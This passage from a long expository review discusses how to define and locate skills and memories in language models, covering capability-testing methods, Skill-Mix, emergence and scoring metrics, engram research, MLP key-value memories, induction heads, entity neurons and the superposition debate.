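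A tester who follows this method runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and counts successes among the rest. If a model refuses 40 sums out of 100 and gets 57 of the other 60 right, its success rate is 95 per cent, not 57. Harding and Sharadin set no pass mark for "reliably", because the right one depends on the capability. For example, a single success at writing hate speech may be alarming. They also advise caution when a tester has discarded most of the outputs.

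Their method works well against memorised test answers, provided that the tester has questions the model hasn't memorised. But a model that has stored the answers to all 8,100 two-digit sums would also pass, because its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording. On their account, it therefore has the skill of two-digit addition, even though it relies entirely on memory. Harding and Sharadin accept the same conclusion about Kevin, who would count as able to detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase in existence. They also say that behaviour can't distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs, and that some cases will require looking inside the model.

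### When one prompt works and another fails

In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several open models three worked examples of an operation on short strings of bits and asked them to complete another. One operation was XOR, which outputs 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Adding the word "XOR" to the prompt raised accuracy well above what the examples achieved alone, and worked better than adding a correct explanation of the rule.

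If a skill is a score, these models have more of it with one prompt than with another, even though their weights are identical. The conditional analysis more sensibly implies that the models have one ability, which some prompts bring out better than others. The keyword may have made the models more likely to attempt XOR instead of some other rule that fitted the examples, or it may have made their attempts more accurate. Harding and Sharadin think worked examples mainly do the first, while asking a model to write out its reasoning does the second. Following the conditional analysis, testers could find out which the keyword did by discarding the answers where the model did not attempt XOR, but Berthon and colleagues did not do this.

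They also tried XNOR, which gives 1 where the bits match. Prompts that named or explained the operation did no better than the examples. A different prompt might have worked, such as one that asked for XOR and then told the model to flip every bit, so these results don't show that the models are bad at XNOR. Because the definition requires only *some* suitable conditions, one successful prompt can establish an ability that any number of failed prompts couldn't rule out.

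The test for trying also has difficulty with prompts that teach. It excludes a prompt that contains the answer, because the model would only be repeating it, but allows one that explains column addition to a model that had no method of its own. Whether such a prompt reveals a skill or supplies one seems to be a matter of degree.

Harding and Sharadin raise another problem themselves. Developers often train chatbots on human preferences so that they refuse harmful requests. This seems to leave most abilities intact and change only how often the model tries, since clever prompts and a little further training can bring the behaviour back. But suppose the training were so thorough that the model never tried to write hate speech under any prompt. Most people would say that it had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed *if* it tried. One plausible fix is to require that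 the model also has a reasonable probability of doing something that would lead to hate speech, though someone would then have to choose another threshold.

### Whether models have competence at all

Some linguists doubt that the distinction applies to language models. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, point to sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", which are grammatical but difficult for people. The usual explanation is that people know the grammar but run out of working memory. This explains why the difficulty grows with each added clause and eases when a pronoun replaces the innermost noun. It also explains how these sentences differ from "John ate apple the", which is simply wrong. Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how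 a language model handles such sentences. They also object that a model supplies only probabilities, while people can recognise that a sentence is correct but unlikely.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives several reasons why a test may understate a model's skill. A model may fail a test about a character's false beliefs because it can't answer in the required format, even though it gives the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Testers often give people instructions and practice trials but give models neither. On many tasks, a model does better when it writes out intermediate steps, which is somewhat like having more time and a sheet of paper.

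These replies show that the same weights can do better or worse depending on the circumstances, which is all that Harding and Sharadin need. Ziv and colleagues also require a grammar that exists separately from the limits on its use. Better scores under better conditions don't show that a model has such a general rule. In one experiment that van Duijn and colleagues describe, GPT-4 correctly decoded messages in a simple code 51 per cent of the time when the message was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. These scores are consistent with two explanations. GPT-4 may have known the code but been less able to apply it when the sentence was unlikely, or it may have had only part of the rule and filled in the rest with plausible guesses.

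### A theory of many skills at once

So far the tester has chosen one skill to examine. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) ask what happens to thousands of skills as models grow. They assume that understanding a text takes several skills together. To work out who "they" are in the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader must understand pronouns and the word "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations.

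They picture a graph that links each piece of text to the $k$ skills it requires. They assume that those skills are drawn at random from the full set, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands the text. A model's competence on a skill is then its success rate on texts that require that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on texts that require both.

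The link to size comes from scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. One of them gives the average loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens as

$$L(N,D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The first term measures the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. Arora and Goyal assume that the remaining terms, called the excess loss, track the model's misunderstandings. Increasing both $N$ and $D$ tenfold roughly halves the excess loss.

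Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of texts, and a model ten times larger makes them on 5 per cent. If the texts are joined at random into pairs, the larger model makes a mistake in at most 10 per cent of the pairs. If each text uses $k$ random skills, each pair of texts uses $2k$, which can be grouped into $k$ random pairs of skills. The larger model's error rate on $k$ pairs of skills is therefore no higher than the smaller model's on $k$ single skills. The rest of the proof uses random graph theory to show that the error rate can be high for only a small share of the skills. Another tenfold increase extends the result to sets of four, and a third to sets of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about $10^{32}$ ordered sets of eight, far more than any training corpus could contain, so a model that handled most of them would be combining skills in ways it had never seen.

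The theory doesn't require a written list of skills, but it assumes that a true list exists and that each text requires a definite set of them. It also doesn't specify what a skill is. If someone assigned every text $k$ colours at random, the same proof would show that competence on most colours, and then on pairs of colours, improves with scale. The mathematics is sound, but it can't show that the skills people name correspond to anything in a model.

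### Skill-Mix

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can combine skills in new ways. The researchers collected 101 skills from textbooks and Wikipedia, including metaphor, red herring and modus ponens, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. The tester picks $k$ skills and a topic at random, gives the model definitions and examples of the skills, and asks for at most $k-1$ sentences about the topic that illustrate all of them. The task is hard for people too, and the researchers took more than seven minutes on average with four skills. Given duelling and four skills, GPT-4 wrote in the voice of a duellist who is as sure of winning as of an object falling to the ground, and who would blame any defeat on the uneven battlefield.

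Another model marks the answers. This table shows how often the best of three attempts earned full marks.

| Model | Marked by | 2 skills | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | GPT-4 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.00 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.13 | – |

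LLaMA-2-70B-Chat graded nearly all of its own answers as successfully combining two skills, but GPT-4 graded most of them as failures. In spot checks, Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 the more accurate grader. But when five language researchers graded the same answers, they disagreed with one another about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with their average.

Yu and colleagues argue that GPT-4 can't have seen all the combinations it got right. With 100 skills taken five at a time and 100 topics, there are

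$$\binom{100}{5}\times 100 = 7{,}528{,}752{,}000$$

combinations. This number alone doesn't settle the matter, because they allow for a training corpus of up to 50 billion sentences, or more than six for each combination. The argument depends on the skills and topics being rare. After removing 17 common skills, Yu and colleagues estimate that an average skill occurs in at most 1.44 per cent of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22 per cent. If they occur independently, the share of five-skill combinations that the corpus contains is at most about

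$$0.0144^5 \times 0.0022 \times (5\times 10^{10}) \approx 0.07.$$

Under stricter marking, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 per cent of these combinations. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the corpus, about five in twelve of its successes would still have been new. With six skills, GPT-4 succeeded on 8 per cent of the combinations. The corpus contains at most 0.1 per cent of them, so nearly all its successes were new.

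The weak point is the independence assumption, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Rhetorical devices may well cluster in the same speeches. They also had to estimate the frequencies from an open dataset, because GPT-4's training data is secret. An error of a factor of two would undo the result for five skills, but it would take a factor of about 80 to undo the result for six, which is therefore much more convincing. The six-skill result is good evidence that GPT-4, now an old model, wasn't just reproducing combinations it had memorised, but it doesn't show that metaphor or modus ponens is a separate unit inside the model.

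### Different lists of skills

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) divides skills into 14 domains with 91 subskills, arranged in three layers. Perception, attention and memory form the basic layer. Language, reasoning, emotion and theory of mind (understanding what others think) come next, and the top layer includes planning, creativity and moral reasoning. The categories come from the study of human cognition. Fang and colleagues say that the domains overlap, and don't claim that the layers match the structure of a language model. Metaphor, which Yu and colleagues treat as a whole skill, would be a small part of one language domain here. Memory, which people usually contrast with skill, is one of the 14 domains.

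Even a statistical list of skills may change when researchers add models and tasks. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying abilities that could explain why some models do well on some tasks and not on others. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) cites an analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks that found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Another analysis, of 60 models on 44 tasks, found eight core skills. Other researchers prefer to identify skills from the model's representations.

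Two lists of skills can differ in length without conflicting if one divides skills more finely than the other. But researchers also disagree about what counts as a skill. Arora and Goyal include knowledge about councilmen and permits among the skills that a text requires, so knowing that Paris is the capital of France would presumably be a skill too. Berthon and colleagues adopt the same theory but say that skills are procedural rather than factual knowledge, which would exclude knowing that Paris is the capital.

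### Sudden skills and the choice of metric

The way a tester scores answers can also determine when a skill seems to appear. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $q^{10}$.

| Accuracy per digit | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit answer exactly right | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
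| Ten-digit answer exactly right | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

When accuracy per digit rises from 0.80 in a small model to 0.95 in a larger one, accuracy on whole ten-digit answers rises from 0.11 to 0.60. Someone who looks only at whole answers may think the larger model has acquired a skill the smaller one lacked. On two-digit answers, such as the one to 36 + 59, the rise is less steep, from 0.64 to 0.90. The same arithmetic applies to memory. If the probability of each token in a 50-token passage rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of sampling the whole passage rises from about one in 70,000 to one in 13.

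Scoring was central to a dispute that began in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones did well. They called the abilities behind this improvement emergent. The finding worried people concerned with safety, because a skill that appears without warning is hard to prepare for. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps in performance came from all-or-nothing scoring and disappeared when the tester gave partial credit. Arora and Goyal wrote the same year that researchers generally accepted that performance on most tasks improves gradually, and they preferred the term "slow emergence".

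Whether partial credit is the better measure depends on its use, though. An invoice with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, so an accountant should care about exact answers, while a forecaster will learn more from accuracy per digit. Carro and colleagues warn evaluators not to confuse the quality they want to assess with the metric they use for it, because evaluators who do so can no longer ask whether the metric is a good one.

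Skills may also appear suddenly even when the overall performance curve is smooth. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) represents skills as points in a random graph, with a link between any two that the language model can combine. Once the average point has more than one link, a single large connected group forms abruptly, and tasks that require many skills together become feasible. A test that mixes different kinds of tasks averages over many such thresholds, so the overall curve looks gradual. The "quanta hypothesis" of 2023 likewise treats skills as discrete units, some much more common than others, whose combined effect on the loss is smooth.

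A jump in an all-or-nothing score is therefore no longer good evidence that the model changed suddenly, but it is still unknown whether individual skills have real thresholds. Some newer work, including *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracks the order in which a model's skills appear during training.

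## The view that memories and skills are parts of the network

Testing a model from the outside can't show whether it adds 36 and 59 or has stored the answer, but many researchers expect to find the difference inside the model. They think a memory or skill is a part of the network, or a small set of parts. If so, someone who has found the right parts should be able to switch them on or off and predict what the model will do. Neuroscientists took the same view of brains more than a century ago, and after discouraging early results, they proved partly right.

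### The search for the engram

In 1904 the German biologist Richard Semon coined the word "engram" for the physical change that an experience leaves in the brain. The psychologist Karl Lashley spent decades looking for one. He trained rats to run mazes, cut out pieces of their cortex and tested them again. Their performance depended much more on how much cortex he had removed than on which part, and in 1950 he reported that he had not found an engram.

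Lashley's cuts removed everything in their path, but later researchers could pick out individual neurons that took part in learning. In 2009 Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues killed a small group of such neurons in mice that had learned to fear a tone, and the mice lost most of their fear. Killing a similar number of other neurons had no such effect. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues marked neurons that were active while mice received shocks in one box. When they switched those neurons on with light in a different, harmless box, the mice froze.

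In a 2015 review, Josselyn, Stefan Köhler and Paul Frankland set out four criteria for an engram. It must be a lasting change caused by a specific experience. It must be able to lie dormant between learning and recall. A suitable cue must be able to reactivate it, a process they call ecphory. Its content must match what the animal learned and can later retrieve.

A memory in a model's weights meets the first two criteria almost automatically, since the weights outlast any conversation and do nothing until an input arrives. For the other two, a researcher has to show that the right cues activate the proposed part and that the part carries the content of that particular memory. The mouse experiments also set a standard of proof: removing the part should remove the memory, activating it should bring the memory back, and doing the same to other parts should do neither.

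### How an MLP layer can store a fact

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Mor Geva and colleagues pointed out that an MLP layer has the form of a lookup table. Each neuron reads with one vector, its key $k_i$, and writes with another, its value $v_i$. The layer compares the incoming vector $x$ with every key and adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match:

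$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \varphi(k_i\cdot x+b_i)\,v_i.$$

Here $b_i$ is a fixed offset, and $\varphi$ can be a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

In a toy model, each vector has four entries, which stand for "the text is about France", "the text asks for a capital", "Paris" and "Rome". At the end of "The capital of France is", attention has already brought the relevant information to the last position, where the vector is $x=(1,1,0,0)$. One neuron has the key $(2,2,0,0)$, the offset $-3$ and the value $(0,0,4,0)$. Its match is $2+2-3=1$, so it writes $(0,0,4,0)$. A second neuron, which responds to any question about a capital, has the key $(0,2,0,0)$, the offset $-1$ and the value $(0,0,1,1)$. Its match is also 1, so it supports both cities equally. The layer adds both outputs to the residual stream, which becomes $(1,1,5,1)$,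 giving Paris a score of 5 and Rome a score of 1.

A request for the capital of Italy gives the vector $(0,1,0,0)$. The first neuron's match falls to $2-3=-1$, which $\varphi$ turns into zero, so only the second neuron writes anything. A sentence about French cheese gives $(1,0,0,0)$ and activates neither neuron. The first neuron therefore behaves like a small engram, in that it stays inactive until both halves of the cue are present and then supplies particular content.

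Keys in a real model don't have labels like these, so Geva and colleagues had to check whether they match recognisable patterns. They sampled keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia and collected the texts that activated each key most strongly. People who read these texts found at least one pattern for every key, and usually several. In lower layers the texts tended to end in the same words, while in upper layers they often shared a topic, such as television series. But for about two thirds of inputs or more, a layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single active neuron in it. As in the toy model, the output came from a sum, but here hundreds of neurons contributed to it. Later researchers used causal tracing and fact editing to look for individual facts in these layers.

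The table can hold parts of skills as well as facts. For example, a key could match "the last digits add up to 15", with a value that makes 5 more likely as the final digit. So the key-value picture explains how a network could store something in a definite place, but it doesn't distinguish memories from skills.

### Skills as heads and vectors

The best-understood skill in a language model is probably a form of copying. *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Generate a question with a", which GPT-2 continues with "question". Two attention heads in different layers can produce this. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "question" also records that "a" came before it. The second, called an induction head, works at the final "a". Its query matches positions that follow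 an earlier "a", so it finds "question" and copies it as the next token.

Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in 2021. A year later, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier parts of a text. Models with one layer, which can't chain two heads together, didn't show the same sudden improvement. Induction also works on random strings of tokens that wouldn't have appeared in the training text. It therefore meets the usual definition of a skill, and researchers can explain in some detail how parts of the network carry it out.

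Function vectors extend the idea to less mechanical tasks. Eric Todd and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites. They identified a small number of attention heads that mattered for many such tasks, averaged each head's output over one task's prompts, and added the averages together to get a single function vector. When they inserted this vector into a prompt with no examples, the model often gave the opposite of the new word. The same procedure worked for countries and their capitals. This suggests that the model may produce "Paris" by combining a general instruction to name the capital with the information that the country is France. The instruction looks more like a skill than a memory.

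Other researchers looked for skills in single neurons. Xiaozhi Wang and colleagues (2022) kept a model's weights fixed and trained a "soft prompt", a short series of artificial input vectors that helps the model with a task. Some neurons' activations on the soft prompt predicted the right answer, and disturbing these neurons damaged performance on that task. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to find neurons whose activations track any chosen measure, including the model's loss on each question.

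When Zhao and colleagues applied it to multiple-choice arithmetic, the neuron that tracked the loss best was related to a shortcut. Its activations were lowest on multiplications where the last digit alone gives away the answer. For example, the product of 56510 and 52373 must end in 0, so a model can pick 2959598230 from the list without multiplying. From the correlation alone, someone might have concluded that the neuron does arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues say that their evidence is only correlational, and they didn't test whether changing the neuron changes the answers.

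### Skills built out of memories

A skill that needs two heads in sequence isn't located in either of them, so it makes sense to look for whole paths through the network. Chen, Zhu and their colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They rewrote every layer exactly as a sum of 29 terms, 25 of which have the form $f(X)\cdot W$. Here $W$ is a fixed table of weights, and $f(X)$ depends on the input and controls how much the model reads from the table. They call these 25 terms "memory circuits" because $W$ contains what the model learned in training. In this scheme, a skill is a set of paths along which the model reads its memories in a certain order.

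To find the paths, they removed connections between memory circuits one by one and kept each removal that left the model's top prediction unchanged. They repeated this on an altered text that didn't call for the skill, and on the last token alone. They attributed a path to the skill if, in enough of the samples, it remained for the original text but not for the other two inputs. They applied the method to three skills of increasing complexity: passing on information about the previous token, induction, and continuing a pattern set by examples in the prompt. Simpler skills mostly used earlier layers, and the paths for more complex skills included those for simpler ones.

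After deleting 500 random paths, the model still gave its original output on 18 to 30 per cent of samples. Deleting a skill's own paths, which numbered between 325 and 622, reduced this to 1 per cent or less, but deleting the paths for any other skill also reduced it to 8 per cent or less. This could be because complex skills contain simpler ones, or because the method mostly finds paths that GPT-2 needs for everything. Lashley's larger cuts had the same problem. Avoiding it requires finding a part whose removal affects one memory or skill and leaves the rest intact.

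### A neuron for Paris

Neuroscientists have long argued about the "grandmother cell", an imaginary neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for its equivalent in seven language models. They took 200 well-known people, places and other entities, and wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For every MLP neuron, they recorded the activation at the last token of the name and expressed it as $z$, the number of standard deviations above the neuron's usual level on 399 unrelated prompts. The neuron with the highest stability score,

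$$S=\frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z},$$

became the candidate "entity cell". The score favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. If one neuron has $z$ values of 8 and 10 on two prompts and another has 2 and 16, both average 9, but the first scores 81 and the second about 12.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the candidate neurons for 198 of the 200 entities were in the first six of 28 layers. For Paris, the search found neuron 231 in layer 1, and it found the same neuron when the prompts spelled the city's name in other scripts. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" also led to a single neuron.

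To test for loss of recall, Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by a negative number. At a factor of $-3$, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppression was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 cells. This intervention is stronger than ordinary ablation because reversing the sign of a cell's activation makes it write the opposite of its usual output. The result therefore shows that the cell can block recall, but not that recall requires it.

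The test for gain is more impressive. The researchers replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. They then set a cell to the value it would have had with the real name. They used 109 questions on which the model, given the real name, ranked the first token of a correct answer among its five most likely tokens. The model met this standard on 2 questions with only the average vector, 2 with a different entity's cell, and 69 with the right cell. One neuron usually worked as well as five. For each entity, the researchers chose the best of nine strengths, some far outside the normal range, which probably inflates the result.

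It is less clear that each cell stands for one entity. In the researchers' list, Madrid shares a cell with Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Each pair ends in the same word, and the search records activations at the end of the name, so some cells may respond to the word more than to the entity. But Mexico and New Mexico have different cells, and Paris has the same cell in several scripts, which shared spelling can't explain.

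The effects were much weaker in other families of models:

| Model | Cells that pass the suppression test, of 200 | Of these, cells that also pass the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same cell for 190 of the 200 entities, so most of these cells survive further training. But the newer Qwen3-8B gave weaker results, and in OLMo, suppressing a cell also damaged recall of facts about the control entity. Either the other models organise entities differently or the search method works unusually well on Qwen2.5.

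Even for Qwen2.5, Yona and colleagues describe the cell as an access point that puts the model into a state from which it can retrieve facts stored across many other components. Similarly, removing an index card from a library can make a book hard to find, even though the book is stored elsewhere. The experiments therefore support a definite location for *which entity the text is about*, but leave open where the model stores what it knows about that entity.

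### Telling a skill from the letter A

Li and Li (2026), in *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, ask for the selectivity that the skill paths lacked. They study four skills in models that process images as well as text: counting objects, judging positions, comparing sizes and comparing distances. They define a skill as an ability that serves a single purpose and can be combined with others. For example, answering "How many apples are on the left of the box?" requires both counting and judging positions.

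This definition implies that the parts that carry out a skill should be *separable*, so that interfering with them affects that skill and few others. They should also be *composable*, so that the parts for two skills together support a task that needs both.

Li and Li also warn that a researcher who measures only failures can mistake a head that helps to output an answer for part of the skill being tested. If the correct answer to a multiple-choice counting question is A, switching off a head that merely helps to output the letter A will make the model fail, even if the head plays no part in counting. To avoid this mistake, Li and Li asked the same questions in different formats, with answers in words or as letters, and with the images redrawn as cartoons or oil paintings. For each image they made a second version with a different correct answer, then patched each head's output from one version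 to the other and measured how far the model's preference moved. A head scored high for a skill only if it had an effect across formats and styles.

They assigned a head to a skill if its score for that skill exceeded its score for every other skill by a sufficient factor. Their measure of separability for the resulting set $H_k$ is

$$\mathrm{Sep}(H_k)=E(H_k,k)-\max_{j\ne k}E(H_k,j),$$

where $E(H_k,j)$ is the percentage of answers on skill $j$ that change when a researcher interferes with those heads, minus the percentage for an equal number of random heads. A score of zero means that the heads matter just as much for some other skill.

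On held-out questions, scores averaged 28.4 for Qwen2.5-VL, 32.6 for Qwen3-VL and 20.0 for Gemma-4. Counting scored especially high, at 55.0 for patching in Qwen2.5-VL. When Li and Li instead chose the 20 highest-scoring heads for each skill, a common method in earlier work, the average in Qwen2.5-VL was $-4.7$, and the heads that mattered most for one skill mattered even more for another.

Heads that the researchers found using worded answers had a separability of 40.1 on worded questions but only 6.7 on lettered ones, so the warning about formats was justified. A search that uses one format can find parts that are causally important but largely specific to that format. Searching with both formats narrowed the gap, giving 32.5 on worded questions and 14.9 on lettered ones, but the scores were still far from equal.

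To test composability, Li and Li disabled the heads for both skills that a task required. They compared this with disabling one skill's heads plus enough random heads to match the total. Disabling both skills' heads did more damage on average in all three models, by 6.3, 8.1 and 3.3 percentage points. But on tasks that combined distance and size, disabling the heads for the two irrelevant skills did more damage than disabling the relevant ones in every model. Erasing the position heads of Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 also affected another skill more than it affected position.

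Li and Li's method also discards heads that several skills share. This is reasonable for someone who wants to adjust one skill without disturbing the others, but it means that a high score shows only that some of the parts used for counting are specific to counting, and other skills may use the rest.

### Whether neurons mean anything

All these searches depend on individual components doing something a person could recognise. For several years most researchers in the field doubted that neurons do, because so many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

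For example, two neurons can represent three features in superposition. The neurons' activations form a plane, and each feature is an arrow of length 1 in that plane, at 120 degrees to the other two. If only the second feature is present, the reading along the first arrow is $\cos 120^\circ=-0.5$, and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero corrects it. But if the first and second features are both present, the reading along the first arrow is $1-0.5=0.5$ instead of 1. Superposition therefore works only if features rarely occur together, as is true of most subjects in a large body of text. Thousands of neurons can hold an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, and any single neuron will respond to many features.

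If this is right, looking for a Paris neuron is unlikely to help, because what a neuron responds to mostly depends on how the network happened to pack features into its neurons. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to express a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very long list.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the case for superposition, withdrew it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that the original evidence was misinterpreted. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and helped write a well-known 2020 article about an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. One of that network's neurons responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. According to the news site Newsroom America (2026), Cammarata now thinks the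 neuron responds to a V shape that both share.

The 2020 article also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, apparently to be stored there for later use. Cammarata now reports that no later part of the network uses that combination. The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed almost entirely incoherent, but after he retrained the network with a better architecture, on the same data and at the same size, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

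Superposition also predicts that unrelated features should crowd into the same neurons when a network runs out of space. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网, in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), describes how Cammarata tested this by retraining one layer of InceptionV1 with 10 neurons instead of 480. The neurons remained intelligible but became broader. One covered curves and rings that about ten neurons had previously divided between them.

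Cammarata's alternative explanation for apparent polysemanticity is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron repeatedly extends what it detects to something related. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron would look arbitrary to someone who hadn't seen how it developed.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is a neuron's positive or negative activation. He concedes that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as "one thing". This matters because almost any set of texts has something in common if described generally enough. If the observer decides how broad a job can be, then whether a neuron has one job depends partly on the observer.

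In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make the claim less dependent on subjective judgement. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the experts at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching it off. Agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than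 anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the hardest to explain away, because a vague description wouldn't help anyone write such a text. Distinguishing relevant passages from random ones is a much easier test. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

"Sparse" can give the wrong impression of how many neurons a prediction needs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Goodfire tested, Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8 per cent, but the figure rises to about 18 per cent if it includes an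 always-active MLP that they left untouched. A description of each neuron would be valuable, but 286,000 descriptions wouldn't explain why the model wrote "Paris".

Other recent work supports parts of Goodfire's case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders did. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also defends the study of neurons. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests a compromise in which the residual stream uses superposition but the neurons don't, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. A neuron could then have a clear function even though the residual stream it reads from and writes to holds many overlapping features.

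Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings. His figure can't be very exact, but it could be roughly right even if most neurons have good labels, because someone can know what each neuron represents without understanding how they work together.

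Facts are also a harder case for Cammarata's argument than images. A network short of neurons can merge ten curve detectors into one and lose only detail. It can't merge the capital of France with the capital of Italy, because half of the answers would be wrong. It could still store both without superposition if each fact came from a combination of broader neurons, such as one for France and one for capital cities. Each neuron would then have a clear meaning, but the fact would have no neuron of its own.

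### What the view predicts

If memories and skills are parts of the network, suppressing the parts that hold a fact should remove it in every wording and language while sparing similar facts. Activating those parts in an unrelated prompt should bring the fact back. Researchers who use different methods should also find the same parts, so finding rival circuits for one behaviour would count against the view. Definitions based on outside tests don't predict what damaging a network will do, because any interior that produces the right outputs satisfies them. The view that memories and skills are parts is also the only one of these approaches that tests directly for a common mechanism.

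The view makes its most precise predictions about the sum 36 + 59. If a model has stored the answer, some small intervention should make it forget this sum and no other. If it has a skill of addition, the parts that produce 95 should also produce the answers to sums that never occurred in training. Damaging the parts that carry the 1 should then cause errors in every sum with a carry, but not in sums without one, such as 32 + 54.

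## The view that memory and skill cannot be separated

Many researchers doubt that a model could be made to forget 36 + 59 and no other sum, because this assumes that the weights behind that answer are used for nothing else. Some argue that a network stores particular items and general rules in the same weights, so no boundary separates them. Others argue that a skill is itself something the network has stored, which would make it a kind of memory.

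### Rules and exceptions in the same weights

Children learning English often say "came" at first, then "comed", and eventually "came" again. The usual explanation in the 1980s was that they memorise a few past tenses, then discover the rule "add -ed" and apply it too widely until they have learned the exceptions. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a neural network that went through the same three stages without being given a rule or a list of exceptions.

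They first explained the idea with a toy network of eight input units and eight output units. Every input turns on one unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. Of the 18 possible inputs, 17 follow the rule, and the exception, 1-4-7, stays the same. Each output unit adds up the weights from the active inputs and tends to turn on if the total is positive.

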